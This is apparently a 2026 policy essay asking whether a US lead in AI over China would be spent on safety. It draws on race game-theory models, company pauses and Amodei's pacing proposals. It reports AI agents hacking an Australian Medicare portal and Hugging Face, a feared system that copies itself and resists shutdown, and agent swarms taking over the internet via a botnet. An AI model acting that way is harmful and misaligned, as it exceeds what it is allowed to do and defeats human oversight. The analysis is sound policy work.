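In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to report it. It sent the report to an email address for public tips, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The government was also slow, as the prime minister's office and the government's cyber security coordinator didn't hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Kwon later conceded that the company should have told those affected much sooner, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

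After that, Australia's institutions did much of what Rice would predict. Journalists obtained the email. A senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages of messages, including some that embarrassed its own staff. A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in public, and both said they would welcome a duty to report such incidents. OpenAI disclosed that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The government began a review and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. US Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. It is hard to imagine China's leaders allowing similar public scrutiny of a Chinese company that had embarrassed them.

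Outsiders could learn only part of what happened, though. OpenAI promised a full report after other AI executives put pressure on it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and the report appeared about five weeks after the company admitted its role. OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the investigators were to look at a single week in July. Their remit did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how it handled the warnings, and the company could remove non-public information from what they published.

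The investigators worked without a fee and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions they mark in the text. They also admit that while drafting they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders to investigate. A court or a regulator with legal powers would not need an invitation.

The record partly supports Rice's argument. Much of the public questioning took place in Australia, which does not lead in AI, so it is evidence for the value of open societies rather than specifically for American leadership. An open country that learns of an American company's failures can investigate them without owning the best models.

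The argument also assumes that there is enough time to correct a failure. The Medicare breach could still be dealt with after an 83-day wait for an email because the agent had taken some files and moved on. Journalists, senators and courts work over weeks and months, and they can deal with a failure that doesn't spread while they investigate. A system able to copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down could escape their reach within nine days, the time OpenAI needed to connect its agents with Hugging Face.

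## Ask whether the lead would be spent on safety

An American lead could give the company that builds an AI system more time to align it, but the lead doesn't make a misaligned system safe. This version of the leadership argument works only if somebody gives up part of the lead by slowing down, because being far ahead doesn't make a developer safer if it keeps going at full speed.

### From "cashing in" a lead to a two-year target

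Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligence, made the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and to compress a decade of progress into a year or less. Much of the alignment work would have to happen during that year, on systems that nobody fully understood. A developer with a rival right behind it would have no time to stop and investigate a worrying result, but one with a comfortable lead could use part of it for alignment work. He thought the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead could decide the outcome, and that two months would leave no margin for safety.

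In Aschenbrenner's account, whoever held the lead could also decide to use it for safety work. He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence by about 2028, so a single national project would hold the lead over China and have no American competitor. That hasn't happened. Several private companies are ahead of China, and they are also competing with each other.

In May 2026 Anthropic turned the argument into a policy target, a US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It thinks tighter chip controls could achieve this, since by one analysis Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In Anthropic's good scenario, China doesn't match the capabilities of America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic also expects a large lead to make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety.

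The paper says much less about spending the lead. In its scenario, the extra months give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms for frontier AI, but the American lead is still growing, so either nobody has spent it or it is growing faster than anyone spends it. The paper's warning that a neck-and-neck race discourages precautions is sound, but companies with a wide lead wouldn't necessarily take them. They might use the lead to win customers or build the next model.

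### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to slow down, giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a group of more capable agents, no better aligned than the ones that carried it out, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

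Amodei saw little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He thinks companies could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and they used it to advance alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would do with the time: run the companies more carefully, improve alignment, learn to interpret what happens inside models, and test them for longer.

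The plan has three steps, which can overlap.

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, with desks, badges and company laptops. They check how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, so that others can verify its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need an antitrust waiver from the government, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law.
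3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, starting with narrow agreements.

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If they slow down by more than that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. He would widen the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, guarding against theft and stopping distillation. According to The Indian Express, he argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits later. This timetable fits badly with his fear of a dangerous swarm within a year. Some controls might add months quickly, but much of the wider lead would arrive after the period that worries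 him most.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that the essay asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States can do both if export controls slow China more than pacing slows its own development. But anyone who supports both has to show that the controls are strong enough, because otherwise pacing shrinks the existing lead.

The same article describes a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The preprint models a two-player race in which the harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake. According to the article, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, not when it has fewer chips. On this view Amodei has his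 priorities wrong, since he devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. But the finding concerns what the laggard wants to do, and a laggard that wants to sprint may be unable to if it is short of chips.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law built on five principles: companies must assess risks, submit to testing and audits, admit embedded evaluators, observe a speed limit on self-improvement, and pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

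He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he seems less worried about China than in September. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his answer is that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Such precautions are easier to defend than a slowdown of a year or two, because they may take only a few months.

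Part 2 is also relevant to whether a careful company has to be in the lead. Amodei tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He believes Anthropic has more of this influence when it leads, but concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field and that a company that is behind still has some influence. Mowshowitz argues that if a company can improve its rivals' habits from second place, it has much less reason to race to superintelligence to set an example, especially since he thinks even Anthropic's practices fall well short of what is needed.

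### What has to be true for a lead to buy safety

The argument depends on five conditions.

1. The lead is real. Either side may be keeping better systems to itself, and a theft could wipe out the difference.
2. The people who decide know roughly how large it is. If estimates run from four months to eight, a cautious official has to plan for four.
3. It belongs to whoever must slow down. A country's lead over China is of little use to a company that fears another American company.
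4. Someone decides to spend it.
5. The time it provides is enough for the safety work to succeed.

A lead is hard to spend on safety because it has other uses. Each month that American developers give up for alignment leaves one month less to repair software before Chinese hackers have an equivalent model, and one month less of military advantage. People who want the lead for those purposes will resist spending it on alignment. They can also argue, often correctly, that next year's models will be more dangerous and that it would be better to save the time until then. But if AI systems are building their successors by then, each month will bring more progress, and a month's pause will mean giving up more of it.

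Companies also have a financial interest in the decision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. The leading company has the most to gain from an agreement that holds everyone in place, but also the most revenue to lose by slowing down alone, so its interest could push it either way. Karpf's conclusion that the industry shouldn't regulate itself doesn't depend on proof of bad faith.

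No one knows whether a year or two would be enough. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) repeats a comparison from an earlier post of Häggström's, which likens the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes slowing to about 50, while Häggström thinks the driver has to stop. The comparison assumes that there is a precipice and that slowing down doesn't help anyone see it, whereas Amodei argues that study at lower speed would show where it is. Progress also depends on effort, since a company that doubled the staff and computing power it devotes to alignment might learn in six months what would otherwise take a year. That would slow the company too, because it would have to take the computing power from its other work.

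### A lead budget

The conditions are easier to judge with numbers. The figures in this example are in months and are illustrative, except for Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months.

| | Lead of 8 | Low end of Anthropic's target | High end of Anthropic's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| National lead over China | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Subtract extra leakage | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract measurement error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
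| Left for the country to spend | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Leading firm's lead over its nearest American rival | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The measured lead already reflects ordinary copying, so leakage here means any further gains China would make while American developers slowed down, for instance by stealing a training method. Subtracting the measurement error leaves a safety margin. If the true lead might be two months shorter than the estimate, a country that used up the whole estimated lead could fall behind without realising it.

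With a lead of eight months, the country could safely slow down by four months, a third of the shorter period Amodei asks for. With a lead at the low end of Anthropic's target, it could slow down by eight months. Slowing down by a full year would require a lead of 16 months, and even a lead of 24 months wouldn't be enough for two years.

The leading firm stays two months ahead of its nearest American rival even if the US lead over China grows. If it slows down alone for three months, it drops to second place, and the new leader may be less careful. To use the national lead for safety, American companies need to slow down together, which requires an agreement or a law. Amodei's second step and his proposed legislation would provide one.

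His own estimates give a similar result. According to Freedom Bunker, Part 2 says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His rule is that the lead should limit the slowdown, so the United States could usually slow down by a year at most, and by less after subtracting for leakage or error. It could slow down for the full "year or two" only if the lead grew, China also agreed to slow down, or slowing down used up less of the lead than the table assumes.

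### Would China slow down too?

The table assumes that Chinese companies keep their pace when American ones slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt this. Chinese developers save effort by following American companies closely, so they would have less to draw on if those companies slowed down. They learn from American models through distillation, use methods that American companies have already proven, and buy training data that has become cheaper.

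The article puts rough numbers on this dependence. It starts with Epoch AI's figure of seven months for the average lag of Chinese models, then adds two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that advantage alone should produce a 13-month lead, but the institute thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half.

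A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that B is the number of months a country can safely spend, and that when American progress slows, Chinese progress slows by a fraction k of that amount. Each month of American delay then costs only 1 − k months of the lead, so the longest affordable slowdown is

B / (1 − k).

If the country could use four months of its lead and k were one half, it could slow down by eight months instead of four. A full-year slowdown would require k to be two thirds. The Institute for Progress didn't estimate k, but it would probably start low, because Chinese companies could keep learning for some time from American models already on the market.

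AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that pacing in the United States alone would slow China. If so, Amodei's rule is too strict, since America could slow down by more than its lead and still be ahead at the end.

American companies' defences against copying may already be making China less dependent on American progress. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that the defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. When a model writes code, though, customers can still see the code and the steps the model took, and anyone can check the code by running it. A campaign of 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba concentrated on software engineering, the skill that matters most for AI that builds its own successor. Stronger defences would widen the American lead, but they would also reduce China's dependence and therefore k, so each month of slowing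 would use up more of that lead.

How much of the lead American companies would give up also depends on how they slow down. ChinaTalk expects that limiting computing power, or the use of AI in AI research, would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer before release would use up little or none of it, because Chinese companies would have to wait for them too. But release delays don't slow the growth of capability inside the companies. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented the attack.

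### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Since 2023 the policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

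The change applies the leadership argument to a single firm, which slows down only when it can do so without losing its place. This approach has some logic, since a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may achieve little. But if American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a firm will seldom meet that condition, and it is least likely to do so in a close race, when people have the strongest motive to cut corners.

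Even so, both leading companies stopped some of their work after the summer's incidents. The table draws on the companies' posts and on reports by Axios, the Associated Press and Reuters, except for the last two rows, which come from Freedom Bunker.

| Company | What it stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
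| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | From late September, with no end date |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | From November to January at least |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | From November, until it gets better at flagging misuse |

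The August pauses ended within weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI said it would end the September pause only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By mid-November it had released another flagship model, so the pause had either ended or allowed a launch. Anthropic's delay was still in effect in early December, and the company says it will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

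These pauses count against the claim that companies can't slow down without a wide lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down with competitors close behind. In the summer and September, they were reacting to failures they had found, not calculating how many months they could lose. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, which makes it the clearest case of a company choosing to give up time for alignment and security.

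The length of the pauses supports the leadership argument better. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but that is only slightly more than a tenth of the shorter period he wants. His American competitors also gained from the pause. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, the last on 18 November.

Still, investors didn't punish the delay. Parekh (2026, *AI*), citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have welcomed the prospect of rules that would also slow competitors.

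Anthropic also adopted a small version of its proposed speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on more capable successors, though it may use it for safety work. Häggström calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement took off, as he supposes, the 14-day waits would add 84 days in total. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days over the same generations, or roughly 12 to 18 months, which is in the range Amodei asks for. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models during the waits. The legal version would use up more than the 6-to-12-month lead Amodei describes, unless China slowed down too.

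### Trump's refusal to slow down

Only the government can commit the whole American lead to safety, and President Trump has declined to. The New Indian Express reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours. Within 72 hours, Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. At the end of September, the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

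Trump's reasoning implies that the US should not give up any of its lead to work on safety, however large the lead becomes, because losing the race would be the worst thing that could happen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a similar view, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China gained the lead.

The White House has accepted outside checks, however. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls and external auditors, and Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Auditors can tell a company that its model is unsafe, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI. A company that slows down because of an auditor's findings gives its American competitors the chance to overtake it.

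A future president or Congress could decide differently, and Amodei has proposed a law in an attempt to persuade them. Without such a law, or a waiver that lets companies agree on limits, a company that wants more time for alignment can use only its own lead of a few months, however far the US is ahead of China.

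## Weigh the risk that trying to win adds

A country can get an eight-month lead by buying more chips or by skipping safety tests. Benchmarks would show the same lead in both cases, but skipping tests creates a danger that could cancel out the gain. Anyone who says the United States must do whatever it takes to win should weigh the risks of racing against the value of the lead. Racing can make developers careless, frighten a rival into attacking, hide AI development from the public, and draw China into a race it might not otherwise have joined.

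### How competition reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; republished in a journal in 2016) describes a simple model of carelessness among teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

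A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much each team minds another winning. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the trailing team. Overtaking is therefore better when

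s − Δ > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to

s > Δ / e.

If the leader sets its safety level above Δ / e, the trailing team will undercut it. If the leader sets it lower, it still wins but runs a greater risk of disaster for no benefit. The leader therefore chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ / e, as Armstrong and colleagues conclude.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
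| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |

The model measures a lead by how much safety a rival would have to give up to erase it. Converting a lead of 0.2 into months requires knowing how much time the precautions take.

Both sides of the dispute can use these results. At an enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 20%, which supports the case for a wide American lead. But at a lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.4 cuts the chance from 80% to 50% without widening the lead. A policy that affects both could easily backfire. If it raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

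People who call a Chinese victory the single greatest risk of AI are in effect arguing for an enmity close to 1. Enmity could also exceed 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out, in which a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three warn that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Wang signed this warning less than two months after telling Trump in an advertisement that America must win the AI war.

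The leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team, and the nearest competitor of a leading American company is usually another American company. Adding competitors generally shrinks that lead. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A wide lead over China would do little to make an American company more careful if it was only weeks ahead of another American company, unless it minded losing to that company much less than losing to China.

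In the model, chance determines how capable each team is, and no team can work to improve its position. The model therefore shows that a large lead makes the leader safer, but not that trying to get one does.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who feel trapped in the race often want to stop but believe that someone worse will build the technology if they do. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies this as the reasoning of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

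In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with payoffs of this kind and change them in three steps. The table shows what one country gets in each outcome, and its rival faces the same situation.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than it seems | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
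| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Making the race more dangerous lowers the payoff when both race, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Once winning is worth only 3, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. In the bottom row, each country does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt their partners.

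The difference matters because trust is useless in a prisoner's dilemma but can settle a stag hunt. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, then with the bottom row's numbers holding back is better when

5q > 3q + (1 − q),

or when q is more than one third. With the top row's numbers, racing is better however trustworthy the rival is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so the one third is purely illustrative.

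They give two main reasons for thinking that racing makes safety work less effective. Much of that work consists of tests that show when a system has become too dangerous to develop further, and these are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. Speed also leaves researchers less time to study each system. If development goes twice as fast, the next generation replaces each one in half the time.

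The last step in the argument is the easiest to dispute. It raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, partly because cooperating countries could agree on safety rules and check that the other side follows them. Someone who expects Beijing to cheat would reject the higher payoff.

Holding back alone is also the worst outcome in every row, so in these tables racing is the better choice against a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't endorse this conclusion. They think no rival is certain to race, and they note that human extinction might be worse than an adversary's victory. If a race between both countries ranked below holding back alone, restraint would be the better choice in the bottom row whatever the rival did.

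In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when each description applies. Two equal countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

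Suppose the rival keeps to the normal pace. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Being first rather than second is worth A − B. Accelerating therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If this is true, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint is stable and better for both. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because once one country accelerates, the other suffers c whatever it does and can improve its chance of winning only by accelerating too.

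This last result assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their model's limitations, and it seems unlikely, since two careless projects have more ways to fail than one. If the second racer added enough danger, a country would do better to hold back even after its rival had accelerated.

In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly, and AGI may arrive in any round. Restraint is easier to maintain while AGI seems far away, because the countries then care more about the ordinary returns from steady development than about the prize for being first. As AGI gets closer, the prize matters more. If that is right, countries that waited for clear signs of superintelligence before seeking an agreement would be negotiating when the temptation to race was strongest.

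Other models suggest that cooperation is possible when the risks are large enough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a race model could create the conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. None of these models can show how large the real risks are.

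### A break-even calculation

A short calculation shows how much extra risk an effort to win can justify. The figures are invented. Suppose an all-out American effort raises the chance of a US win by 20 percentage points, and catastrophic misuse of AI is 15 points less likely if the United States wins. The effort then reduces the chance of catastrophic misuse by

0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03,

or 3 points. If loss of control would be as bad as the misuse, the effort pays only if it adds less than 3 points to the risk of losing control.

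The result is smaller than many people would expect from figures of 20 and 15. The effort helps only in the one case in five where it changes who wins, but cutting corners adds danger even when the United States would have won anyway.

The calculation has the same form as RAND's condition. If x is 0.3, accelerating raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If winning would lower the risk of catastrophe by 15 points, accelerating reduces the overall risk only when c, the risk it adds, is less than 3 points (20% of 15).

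Changing one assumption at a time gives very different limits.

| Assumption | Loss-of-control risk the effort may add |
|---|---|
| The original figures | 3 points |
| The effort raises the chance of a US win by only 5 points | 0.75 points |
| Misuse is 50 points less likely under a US win | 10 points |
| Loss of control is twice as bad as the misuse | 1.5 points |
| An American winner is also 5 points less likely to lose control | 4 points |

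Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would almost certainly lead to lasting tyranny can justify a large risk to prevent it, unless they also think the United States would probably win anyway, because then the effort would seldom change the result. People who say America is far ahead and also demand an all-out effort should explain how much that effort would improve its chances.

A fuller calculation would subtract any added risk of war and of abuse of power by the winner, and add the benefits of getting safe AI sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that such systems could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so a delay would harm people too. The calculation also depends on one country winning outright, which may not happen.

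This calculation is more useful for individual policies than for "the race" as a whole, because the policies carry very different risks. Guarding a laboratory against theft could raise the chance of a US win without making its AI harder to control. But if skipping a month of safety tests raised the chance of a US win by one percentage point, it would lower the chance of catastrophic misuse by 0.15 percentage points, or about 1 in 670. The tests would be worth keeping if they reduced the risk of losing control by more than that.

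### Evidence that companies trade safety for speed

OpenAI's record somewhat supports the idea that competition makes developers less careful. The company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but disbanded the team in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a Fortune report that OpenAI never kept the promise. The "low double-digit percentage" that OpenAI reported for alignment in 2026 may still be less than a fifth, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

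In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to assess the dangers of new models, when it had once given them months. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could be true, since a computer can do in an hour what once took people a week, but people still need time to look for failures that automated tests don't cover.

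The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. A new clause allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

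One argument for such a clause is that a company's safeguards protect people less once an equally dangerous model is available without them. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Companies often rewrite these documents, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. The clause is evidence of OpenAI's position in April 2025, and anyone citing it as current policy would need to check the latest version.

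Haste doesn't always reduce safety. Abraham and colleagues report that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Longer hours could speed up safety research as well as product development, but tired people make more mistakes.

This evidence shows that companies loosened their precautions under pressure, but not that the pressure came from China. OpenAI's clause applied to any frontier developer, and the company's closest competitors are American. Competition doesn't always lead companies to loosen their precautions, as the pauses of 2026 show.

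### Why a wide lead could provoke a war

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They accept two premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and want to survive. They then ask what China or Russia would do if the United States were about to succeed.

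Nuclear powers deter each other because each could retaliate after an attack. A superintelligence could end that deterrence if it found an enemy's hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or built an impenetrable missile defence. A rival that expected this would have to act before the American project was finished. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber weapons or conventional missiles, hoping that the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think that being able to make such limited attacks may make war more likely, because the attacks seem less dangerous to the government ordering them.

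In their view, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win. The premises rule out ignorance of the stakes, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide, so the remaining possibility is a close race in which rivals think they could still win.

But a close race also puts developers under the most pressure to neglect safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more care as its lead grows. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a growing lead also gives a rival more reason to attack. Someone who favours a two-year lead should therefore say how the United States would reassure China that it wouldn't use the lead to disarm the country or overthrow its government.

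American statements may make this harder. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he writes of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese leaders might reasonably conclude that an American victory would end their government.

There are good reasons to doubt that war would follow. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Others expect spies to make any advantage temporary. A government that believed either claim would have less reason to attack.

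However, Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival could see that an intelligence explosion was under way. Taiwan adds to the risk because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status could already lead to war between China and the United States.

War could also start by accident. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to check whether an attack is real. A weaker country might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even the impression that one side could find the other's weapons would encourage both to keep their forces ready to launch at short notice.

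Experts disagree about whether speed makes this better or worse. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps proposes that faster development of AGI could improve strategic stability, while Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition risks disaster. Rendall and colleagues cite Kreps, among others, for the hope that AI would be less prone than people to the misjudgements that lead to war. That would help only if the AI gave good advice and governments trusted it.

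If the assumptions behind the race are right, losing control of a superintelligence would also be more dangerous. A superintelligence that could defeat a great power's armed forces could, if it escaped control, defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up. Such rapid growth would leave developers less time to notice and correct a fault.

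This objection applies to a race for superintelligence, not to every attempt to lead in technology. The United States could try to have the best chips and the most useful AI products without seeking dominance over China. Katzke and Futerman think other countries could recognise a superintelligence project because it would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful in 2026, because American companies pursue superintelligence while selling their models to ordinary customers. A Chinese official could find it hard to tell a commercial data centre from a military threat.

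### How secrecy weakens oversight

A country that wants to stay ahead has good reason to hide its methods from its rivals, which usually means hiding them from its own citizens too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race encourages secrecy just when legislatures and the public need information to decide how to handle a dangerous technology. Katzke and Futerman see the same problem in a government project, which would have to move quickly and in secret, with little public say over who would control the result.

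Secrecy is particularly damaging to Condoleezza Rice's version of the leadership argument. If the effort to win puts frontier laboratories under military security, then journalists, courts and independent researchers will see less of what happens there. The United States would still be an open society, but the laboratories, where openness matters most for AI safety, would be closed.

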